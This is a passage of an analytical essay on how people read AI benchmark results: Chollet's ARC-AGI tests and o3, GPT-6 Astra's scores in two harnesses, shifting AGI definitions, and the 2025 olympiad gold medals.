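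Other people could check part of Chollet's reason. ARC Prize published o3's answers, including its failures on about 9% of the public puzzles, which the foundation described as straightforward for people. Chollet also followed the rule that success and failure must both count. In June he had treated low scores as evidence that LLMs could not adapt, and in December he treated a high score as evidence that o3 could. A forum post about a later version of the test, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, makes the point that a system that fails isn't AGI, but one that passes may not be either. That is a reasonable way to use a test, provided a pass still slightly raises one's estimate that the system is AGI.

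Chollet did less well at admitting the missed expectation. He wrote that everyone's intuitions needed updating, but he didn't mention that six months earlier he had doubted an LLM would reach 80% within a year. Whether he needed to mention it depends on whether o3 counts as an LLM, since his doubt was only about LLMs.

### Was o3 still a language model?

Chollet now described o3 as doing a form of "deep learning-guided program search", almost the phrase he had used for his own proposal. In his account, o3 writes many possible chains of reasoning, each a kind of program in ordinary language, and another model helps pick the good ones. If he is right, the result would confirm his theory and leave his doubts about LLMs untested.

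The explanation easily passes the first of the five questions. He had described the hybrid in June and said that it would solve the puzzles. He had also complained that LLMs did not adapt while working on a problem, and o3 does much more work at that stage than GPT-4 did. He could reasonably say that o3 differed from the models he had criticized.

The claim about search was much harder to check. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and Chollet admitted that outsiders could only speculate. He suggested that it resembled AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that examines a branching tree of possible moves. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he argued that o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model", meaning a single model producing one token after another, without a separate search.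 Mitchell did not know which was right.

No public account of o3's design has settled the matter, but later work made Lambert's version more plausible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length and was roughly as good as o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Its developers used reinforcement learning on an ordinary language model, and R1 doesn't use tree search when it answers. They also trained an experimental version without first showing it worked examples of human reasoning, which counts against another of Chollet's suggestions, that systems like o3 depend on reasoning data labelled by human experts. R1 shows that this sort of reasoning doesn't require the kind of search system Chollet described, though it doesn't show what OpenAI did.

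Chollet also changed what he meant by "program". In June, he had contrasted LLMs with systems that build programs from logical operations, much as a programmer writes Python. In December, he also counted a chain of reasoning in English as a program. To his credit, he said openly that this differed from his earlier meaning. He explained that the difference mattered because a computer can run a Python program to check whether it works, while only another model can judge a chain of English sentences. But if any LLM that reasons its way to an answer is doing program search, no success by an LLM could count against his theory. And if o3 had scored 10%, it would have been natural to call that another failure of LLMs. A fair test of the theory would have required deciding beforehand which kind of system o3 was.

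So calling o3 different from GPT-4 was justified, but calling it program search was a guess that later evidence has not favoured. On the simplest scoring, Chollet's June forecast was wrong, because he doubted that a language model trained to reason would pass 80% and one did within about six months. He had only said he was "pretty skeptical", so the miss was modest. Patel's friends did better on whether reasoning would be hard to add, since OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason, three months after the interview.

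### The dispute over training

Other skeptics discounted the result more heavily. The next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus called the demonstration impressive but warned against taking demos seriously before outsiders had examined the product. In a longer post, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he complained mainly about the presentation. Viewers of OpenAI's launch video could easily think that o3 had attempted the puzzles without training, as a person would, when it had trained on hundreds of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had added to the confusion by saying that the company had not "targeted" the test. Marcus also objected that the graphs from both OpenAI and Chollet left out work from an MIT laboratory, whose score was about halfway between those of o1 and o3.

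He accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules, which allow training on the public set. He wanted to see a score for o3 without that training, and he reported that Chollet agreed. This was the right request, because it would have let people measure how much the training helped instead of arguing about it.

People at OpenAI said that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and denied that anyone had tuned the final version further for this test. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a forum post whose title states the training discount in its strongest form, was later edited to mention these denials. Its author took them to mean only that OpenAI had not made a separate version of o3 for the test. Both sides could be right about the facts. A general-purpose model can still have been trained on the test's sample questions, and a small share of the training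 data might still matter a good deal on puzzles as unusual as these.

Chollet's own report contains a better reason to discount the result than either of these. He noted that simple brute-force methods had reached up to 50% years earlier, and that a large combination of prize competition programs that use little compute could now score 81% on the private puzzles. Nobody thought those programs had general ability, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks. This reasoning applies less to o3, though, because people built those programs for this one test, while o3 also did well on mathematics and coding.

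The comparison that Marcus wanted became partly possible in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to the public. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data probably included some of the public puzzles. It also used less computing power and was tuned for chat and other products. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Both scores are well below December's 75.7%, but the two models differed in too many ways to tell how much of the drop came from the lack of direct training. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, so direct training on the puzzles can't explain most of the progress since GPT-4o.

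Marcus later made a stronger charge in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*. The title is accurate in that the public couldn't get the December performance from the model on sale. But the later test used a different model with less computing power, so it wasn't a failed replication. It supports a complaint that OpenAI advertised one thing and sold another, without showing that the December scores were wrong.

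Mitchell was more interested in how o3 got its answers. She had liked Chollet's benchmark because a solver was supposed to need little or no practice on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and little computation. She didn't apply these standards only to OpenAI, and the winners of the 2024 prize competition, from outside the company, had disappointed her for the same reasons. She had first written on Bluesky that solving the puzzles by brute force defeated their purpose. The next day she withdrew the term "brute force" because o3's attempts are guided by what the model has learned and are not blind trial and error.

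She then asked whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles. A program may do well by using shortcuts. She gave the example of an AI system that had become very good at Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. It did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. She proposed testing o3 on variations of the same puzzles, and on the same ideas in other settings.

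Her group later did some of this work. In *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, Beger, Fu and colleagues ran o3 on ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles that each test a single idea, such as top and bottom. They asked o3 for the rule as well as the grid. Sometimes it drew the correct grid but gave a rule that was unrelated to the intended idea and didn't fit all the examples. This doesn't prove that o3 was using shortcuts, because a model's stated rule may differ from whatever produced its answer. But Mitchell had tested her suspicion with an experiment that could have counted against it, which most people who discount a result don't do.

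Enthusiasts' statements need the same checking. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Lambert called o3 the first model to pass the 85% threshold "for completing the ARC AGI prize", but immediately added that it had not done so on the prize's own test set and had exceeded the cost limits. The claim is fair enough with those caveats but would be an overclaim without them, because o3 could not enter the competition, which required programs to run without an internet connection.

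### The forecast for ARC-AGI-2

Chollet made one new prediction in his December report. He wrote that early data suggested o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the benchmark, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Readers could check this prediction later, unlike a bare statement that o3 was not AGI.

The released o3 scored far below 30% on the new puzzles. The Decoder reported a score below 3% in April 2025, and the figure published in May was 3.0% at medium effort. Chollet was right that the puzzles would be very hard for it, but his forecast was about the December model at full power, which nobody outside OpenAI could run any more. That stronger model might well have scored below 30% too, since the released one fell so far short, but this is a guess because the December model had beaten the released one by more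 than 20 points on ARC-AGI-1.

His prediction was also less risky than the result might suggest. He had seen early data, his foundation was designing the new puzzles to be hard for AI, and he wrote only that the score could "potentially" fall so low. A low score was therefore likely whether or not o3 had some general ability, so it should change a reader's opinion of o3 only a little. The claim about people was riskier, because anyone can make a test that machines fail by making it hard for everybody. If people had found the new puzzles nearly as hard as o3 did, o3's 3% score would have shown very little about what it lacked.

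## Check whether the test or the definition changed: ARC-AGI-3 and the claim of AGI

Chollet expected people to find ARC-AGI-2 easier than they did. He had predicted that a smart person would score over 95%, but when the foundation tested it on more than 400 members of the public before its March 2025 launch, they averaged about 60%. That average doesn't directly test his prediction about smart people, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. People still scored far higher than the released o3, which got 3%.

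The organizers had been preparing ARC-AGI-2, a harder test, since 2022 and had announced it before o3's score came out. So it can't have been a response to o3, even though they released it three months after o3 beat the first test in December 2024.

Even a test planned early moves the goalposts if its makers use it to take back what they had said a pass on the old one would mean. Chollet had said in December that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, and he didn't withdraw this when the model failed the harder puzzles. He had also written in the same report that passing ARC-AGI would not mean achieving AGI.

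Models then caught up quickly. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2025, and a version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. In September, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* listed five models with scores from 89.2% to 95.0%, with Astra the highest.

Anyone who had cited o3's 3% as proof that language models can't handle new problems now had to explain the 95%. One possible explanation is that the laboratories had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2, as Chollet wrote in a February post quoted in a Hacker News thread that intenex began. If so, the 95% is weaker evidence that models can handle new problems than the same score from an unprepared model would have been.

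Replacing an old test also has a practical purpose, because when nearly every leading model passes it, the scores are no longer much use for comparing them. Astra leads OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by only 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, but by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games, each with several levels. One is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player what the guards do or how to win, so the player has to move around, watch what changes and work out the aim.

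The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions, while the best of the four leading models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. ARC Prize revised its figures in April, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) puts Opus 4.6 in the lead with 0.50%.

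These percentages are not the share of games won. The benchmark compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline:

score for a level = (baseline actions ÷ the system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only moves that change the game count. Later levels carry more weight. The organizers also planned to stop a system after five times the human number of actions, but this makes little difference to the score, since a win at that point would earn only 4%.

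A critic who posts as scaling01 argued that the foundation had designed this method to produce low scores, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. The squaring does make a score hard to interpret. Ignoring the extra weight of later levels, a system could get 25% by winning every level in twice the baseline number of moves, or by winning a quarter of the levels efficiently and failing the rest. The foundation said it used squaring to penalize systems that find the answer by trying everything. It published that reason with the test, so it didn't invent the reason later to discount a good result.

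The comparison with people was more misleading. The launch baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would also have scored below 100%. The 100% that headlines gave for people, against less than 1% for machines, meant only that somebody had solved each game. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48%. Using that estimate instead makes little difference for the models of March 2026, the best of which scored about a hundredth of it. It matters more for Astra, whose 62.7% is well below 100% but above the estimated average. This comparison assumes the secret games are about as hard for people as those in the logs.

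### Astra's two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed close to zero for a while. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* recorded 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

On 3 September, the day Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's results on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and used compaction, which summarizes a long history so that it fits in the model's working memory.

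| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. Oddly, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

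Astra was still expensive compared with people. The foundation had paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. The $18,817 run covered fewer than 135 games, so it cost more than $139 a game.

### Which harness is fair?

Five weeks before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised the question of memory. It reported that Sol's 7.8% had puzzled staff, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They watched some of its attempts and found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and a few notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

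When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in explaining the poor score, and it found this explanation only after seeing the result. But other people could test the explanation, because both settings are available to any developer. It also implied that later models would gain from the same settings, and ARC Prize's runs of Astra confirmed that they did.

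The case for the Standard harness is that it makes models comparable. If each company brings its own software, nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the engineers. For example, researchers working with Duke University hand-built a harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game they knew, but the model still scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet objects that people have put their own intelligence into such software. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness and decide for itself what to write down.

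On the other side, OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. Using the same harness to discard every model's reasoning handicaps some models more than others, because a model trained to rely on its notes will lose less. The comparison with people also supports using the adapter, since the human testers didn't forget their plans after every move. Chollet's objection has little force here because the Duke harness contained help with particular games, whereas retained reasoning and compaction are general settings with no information about any game.

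Which harness is better depends on the claim. The Standard score is safer for ranking different companies' models, and the adapter score is more accurate for describing what a developer can get out of Astra. ARC Prize now plans to publish both, clearly labelled, whereas in March its official leaderboard used only the common interface. The foundation announced this change, gave its reasons and kept the old score beside the new one, so it wasn't moving the goalposts.

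OpenAI was less careful. The table in its launch post lists Astra's 99.9% from the adapter beside Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% from the Standard harness. A footnote gives Astra's harness, but a reader who skips it will think that OpenAI's score rose by 92 points in one generation. In July, the company had advised people to compare models using retained reasoning and compaction. Following that advice would have put Sol's score at about 30%, according to an estimate that intenex quotes from OpenAI's own scorecard. Astra leads Sol by about 55 points in one harness and 70 in the other, so the mixed comparison exaggerated an advance that was already impressive.

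Many journalists repeated it, including The Next Web, which admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage hadn't mentioned the harness. The same article reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5, an older model from one of OpenAI's competitors, cleared every level. This suggests that Astra isn't the only model that can finish these games with a good harness, though clearing every level doesn't guarantee a score of 100%, because extra moves lower the score.

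### Figures that changed after the launch

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had altered several numbers within hours. Some changes made Astra look better. OpenAI lowered Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of false statements, from 4.2% to 2%. It also lowered the reported score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 87.8% to 78%.

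Other changes went the opposite way. Two Anthropic models gained almost two points each on a health benchmark, and Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reduced Astra's lead. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate of the models people could actually use. By 5 September it had restored the hallucination, FrontierMath and cybersecurity figures to those in the first copy.

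A draft that OpenAI gave to journalists before the launch put Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published post put it at 99.9%. In ARC Prize's table, the first score matches the adapter run at maximum effort and the second matches the run at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better run. Its post says that it reports the highest score at any effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that laboratories can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that test set-ups usually keep changing in the last days before a launch, but he wanted companies to say what they had changed whenever they revised a score.

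Chen's rule would have removed most of the suspicion. The edits don't look like a scheme to inflate Astra's results, since some made the results look worse and OpenAI reversed several. But OpenAI left outsiders to find the edits in an archive, and it gave Fortune three different explanations for the post's brief disappearance: first a software bug, then an internet outage, then a reason it could not disclose. None of this affects the 62.7% or the 99.9%, which ARC Prize measured itself.

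### What ARC Prize had said, and what it conceded

ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It said it had made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. But Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* said in its first sentence that the foundation expected the test to give that warning. A reader who saw only this report might have felt cheated by ARC Prize's statement in September. In the same article, though, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, which is close to what the foundation said about Astra five months later.

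The foundation also gave up its own belief that the number of actions would still separate people from machines. Before the launch, it had expected that a machine might solve a game but would need far more exploration. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize restated its old hypothesis, said it still holds for brute-force methods, and accepted that it fails for the best models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

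In March, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. In September, ARC Prize described the baseline in that comparison as the median among the players who completed a level, which is normally easier to beat, without mentioning the difference. ARC Prize may use one baseline for the score and another for this comparison. But if it changed the baseline behind the score, the percentages from March and September are not fully comparable. ARC Prize should say which is the case. Astra's average lead over the median is so large that using the March baseline would probably not reverse the general conclusion, but it might well lower the 96%.

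Chollet admitted a missed forecast too. In February he had expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and faster if the laboratories targeted it. After Astra, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated. He could have defended his forecast by pointing out that his February post was about models with a minimal harness, and that Astra was still well short of a perfect score in the Standard harness, but he didn't. This was a better response than the one he gave to o3, when he left out his own earlier doubts. In 2025 he had already moved his date for AGI from about ten years away to about five, or around 2030.

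Other people still use Chollet's older views without accounting for Astra's result. On 3 October 2026, a month after that result, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* presented his complaint, from the 2024 interview with Patel, that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet writes that language models are improving on ARC-AGI but that none has come close to the mark. Astra had by then scored 98.5% on the first version, 95.0% on the second and at least 62.7% on the third.

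A fourth test may be harder to defend than the second and third. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is thinking about how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build better AI systems. ARC-AGI has always used tasks that ordinary people find easy, and most people can't do AI research. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A test of research might still fit that definition, since some humans have the skill, but failing it would no longer show that a machine lacks an ability almost everyone has. If the foundation builds such a test, it should say that the standard has changed.

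### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In another remark, quoted by Information Age, he said more tentatively that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model.

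The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9%, but Brockman gave a different reason. Fortune (2026) reports that he considered computer use, meaning an AI's ability to work a computer as a person does, the possible start of that era. He also acknowledged that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he had originally predicted. His statement describes how he thinks AGI arrived, but doesn't explain what he counts as AGI.

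OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune paraphrases "most" as "all", which makes the standard stricter. Even under the original wording, there is little evidence that Astra qualifies. OpenAI's launch post reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 40.9% on a set of internal data-science tasks. The post gives no human results, so these scores don't show whether Astra does better or worse than people. Showing that Astra meets the charter's definition would require comparisons with people across most kinds of paid work.

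OpenAI did not publish an easier definition of AGI, though some of its critics say it lowered the bar. According to a report by The New Stack that Siegler quotes, when a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer a trigger in a contract (a reference to an earlier agreement with Microsoft) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No score could show that a model falls short of a spiritual concept. Brockman was open about finding the term fuzzy, which counts in his favour, but he announced that a standard had been reached without applying OpenAI's own written definition.

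Sam Altman's descriptions of AGI have varied even more. Commenters in the thread that intenex began quote him as saying that AGI is roughly a median human you could hire as a remote co-worker. They also quote a 2023 interview in which he was asked about an AI that was very good but couldn't discover new physics. Altman said he disliked the term AGI but wouldn't call such a system "done with the mission". Almost no median co-worker can discover new physics, so a system could meet the first standard and fail the second. An enthusiast who can choose between the two after seeing a model will nearly always find one that supports the conclusion they want.

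Huang had gone further than Brockman with less explanation. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) notes that on an earnings call shortly before his September post, he had called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. Both statements could be true if AGI means something different for each task, but then it would no longer be general. His March claim had limits that the September post lacked. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang put the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero.

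Real interest rates provide a rough check that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI. Economists told Roytburg that these rates should rise if AI were about to cause explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Markets showed little sign of this after Huang's announcement. However, interest rates reflect what investors expect for the economy, and investors can be wrong. A system could also meet a modest definition of AGI without causing explosive growth.

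### Did the critics raise the bar?

Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester accused Marcus of replacing an easier definition with his ten requirements, and said the new list came close to describing superintelligence, meaning abilities well beyond any person's.

The first part of this charge is wrong, because Marcus didn't invent the ten requirements to keep Astra out. They come from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and the two men took them from two earlier essays by Marcus. The definition is newer. It appeared in October 2025, in a paper led by Dan Hendrycks with Marcus among the co-authors.

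The second part is fairer. Many people can do some of the ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of almost any new video game in a few hours. Others, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require a good professional. But three require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, which hardly anyone could produce. A system that did all ten would be far more capable than any single person, so the full list is a poor test of whether a machine matches ordinary human intelligence.

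In his first reaction to Astra, which gleem quotes, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, as far as he knew. His claim is probably weakest on the video-game task. Astra learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's July post describes the older Sol winning a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after Sol's training data ended. ARC-AGI-3's games are tiny and Slay the Spire 2 is only one title, so neither result comes near "almost any" new game. Both are still partial successes on a task he had listed in advance, and he could have said so. He also complained that enthusiasts had got an early look at Astra and skeptics had not. That is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI's launch, but it doesn't show that any of the results were wrong.

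Forrester's argument has errors. The analysts wrote that leading models had scored only 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before Astra, but Opus 5 had already reached 30.2%. They also wrote that Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's harness and wrote its own Python libraries during play, but it wrote those libraries in a different harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. ARC Prize warns that PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such tools. Forrester relies on those libraries to conclude that Astra can build tools, one of Forrester's three criteria for AGI.

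Marcus could have made a stronger case with the definition he had signed. It describes AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, and it gives equal weight to ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and the long-term storage of new memories. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero on long-term storage. Forrester itself says that Astra loses whatever it learns when a run ends, so Astra would probably do badly on that ability too. Almost any adult would do better, and Marcus could have pointed this out without asking for a Nobel Prize.

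## Decide what a result shows: the 2025 olympiad gold medals

People can disagree about a result even when the test and the definition stay the same. The International Mathematical Olympiad kept its usual format in July 2025, and two AI laboratories reported the same score on its six problems. Skeptics and enthusiasts mostly accepted the score and argued about what it showed.

### Two scores of 35

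Students took the exam in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an unreleased language model had solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6. Two days later, Google DeepMind reported the same result for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Both companies said their models had read the official problem statements and written ordinary proofs within the students' time limit, two sessions of four and a half hours each. According to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), the models were the first AI systems to reach the gold-medal score.

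Google's score had official backing from the IMO, while OpenAI arranged its own grading. The IMO's own markers, called coordinators, graded Google's answers, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points in a statement that Google released and Dawn (2025) quotes. OpenAI recruited three former medalists, who graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the mark. It also published the proofs, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes.

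Even grading by coordinators may have been less formal than it sounds. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking for on-the-spot judgements of AI answers. Students' marks, by contrast, come from a confidential marking scheme and discussion among several people.

The companies also disagreed about when to announce their results. Demis Hassabis, in a post Willison quoted, said Google had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to get their acclaim first. OpenAI's Noam Brown said a board member had asked him only to wait until after the award ceremony, and he had done so. OpenAI may have been rude to the students, but that doesn't affect whether its proofs are correct.

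Commentators give different counts of the gold medals. IMO's *Results* lists 72 among 630 contestants, with a cut-off of 35 points. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* gives 67, which was the number at the closing ceremony according to Radio Kraków's *Sukces krakowskich licealistów w Australii to najlepszy wynik od ponad 50 lat*. The individual rankings in IMO's *Team Score Distribution* put students with 35 points in joint 27th place and those with 34 in 73rd. So 26 students beat the two models' score of 35 and 46 matched it, although several commentators say 45 did.

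### Which part was surprising?

On one public forecasting question, the median date for an AI to win an IMO gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Two well-known forecasters had made a bet on it in 2022. On the prediction market Manifold, the price for a gold in 2025 had once been around 85% but had fallen to about 40% before OpenAI's announcement, according to users who discussed it that week.

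These forecasts mostly covered any kind of AI. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, working with a separate geometry program, scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the system spent days on some of them. Many people expected a system of this type to get the missing point, but few expected gold from a language model that writes in English. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on new contest problems before anyone can train on them. It reports that the top models scored slightly less than 40% on the 2025 olympiad, too low for a bronze medal.

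Brown called the result a milestone that many had considered years away. That was fair for language models but less so for AI in general, since the median forecast a year earlier had put the milestone in 2026. His colleague Alexander Wei, who led the work, brought up a bad forecast of his own. In 2021 he had predicted that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier benchmark, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

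### Burnham's forecast

Before the contest, Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, wrote down what each outcome would mean. He called medals "a fickle metric" because people and models find different problems hard, while the gold cut-off depends only on how the students do (Epoch AI, 2025). The IMO's records support his point, since AlphaProof's 28 points would have won gold in 2021, when the cut-off was 24.

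He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result, but expected it would probably win with long case-by-case arguments, which would teach him little. He gave a 60% chance that at least one LLM would solve three problems. He gave only a 5% chance that an LLM would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Solving five of the six problems requires solving at least one of those two, so his forecast implied at most a 5% chance that an LLM would solve five, as both models did.

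Burnham also said that a gold or silver medal for an LLM would show that LLMs were getting better at proofs, which would help mathematicians but not be clearly important beyond that. If an LLM solved problem 3 or 6, he thought that would be at least "a leap forward in their proof-writing capabilities". A creative solution would impress him most, but he said he would have to read the proofs to judge whether they were creative.

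### "We didn't learn much"

Three weeks after the contest, Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals revealed little about progress. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates problems in steps of five, where 5 is very easy by olympiad standards, 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". Chen warns that the ratings are only his opinion and tells readers not to take them seriously.

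| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | How the models did, according to Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Used a lot of algebra to replace one simple observation |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it; "do the obvious thing" works |
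| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

Burnham argued that the exam had a large gap in difficulty between the first five problems and problem 6. Since 2000, only one other year had at least five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty, and problem 6 was one of the three hardest of the period. The scores therefore showed only that the limit of the models' ability lay somewhere between medium and very hard problems. A third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs, which fits his argument because systems of different ability would get the same score on an exam like this.

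Problem 3 shows what he meant by a direct route. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, where f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). The task is to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is always at most c times n. Setting a and b both equal to n immediately shows that f(n) divides n^n. Trying prime numbers then leaves two cases, either f(n) = n for every n or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.

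In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n), and set a = n and b = r. Then r must divide r^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2, and some further work gives c = 4. The steps take some care, but a solver can find the main ones by trying the obvious values.

Chen (2025) supports this view of problem 3 in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. He was one of the problem's coordinators, and he writes that he got up at 5 a.m. to try it and had a full solution by 6, although he usually feels lucky to solve such a problem in four and a half hours. He says he knew then that it was much easier than the jury expected.

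### What Burnham had committed to beforehand

It matters whether Chen rated the problems before he knew how the models had done. The 4 June edition of his scale stops at 2024, and it is unclear whether he published the 2025 ratings before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote his recollection of the early morning ten days later, on 29 July, so hindsight could have affected it.

The students' marks make this less important, because nobody could have adjusted them to play down an AI result that was not yet public. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) came out on 18 July, the day before OpenAI's claim, and gave the gold cut-off as 35. That was the highest cut-off since 2005. Three of the six British students got full marks on problem 3, and none of them scored on problem 6.

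Burnham's discount was well supported, but he had committed to only part of it in advance. Before the contest he had written that medals were fickle and that readers should look at the individual problems, but he had not made an exception for an easy problem 3. He had judged a problem's difficulty by its position in the exam, which was a poor guide that year.

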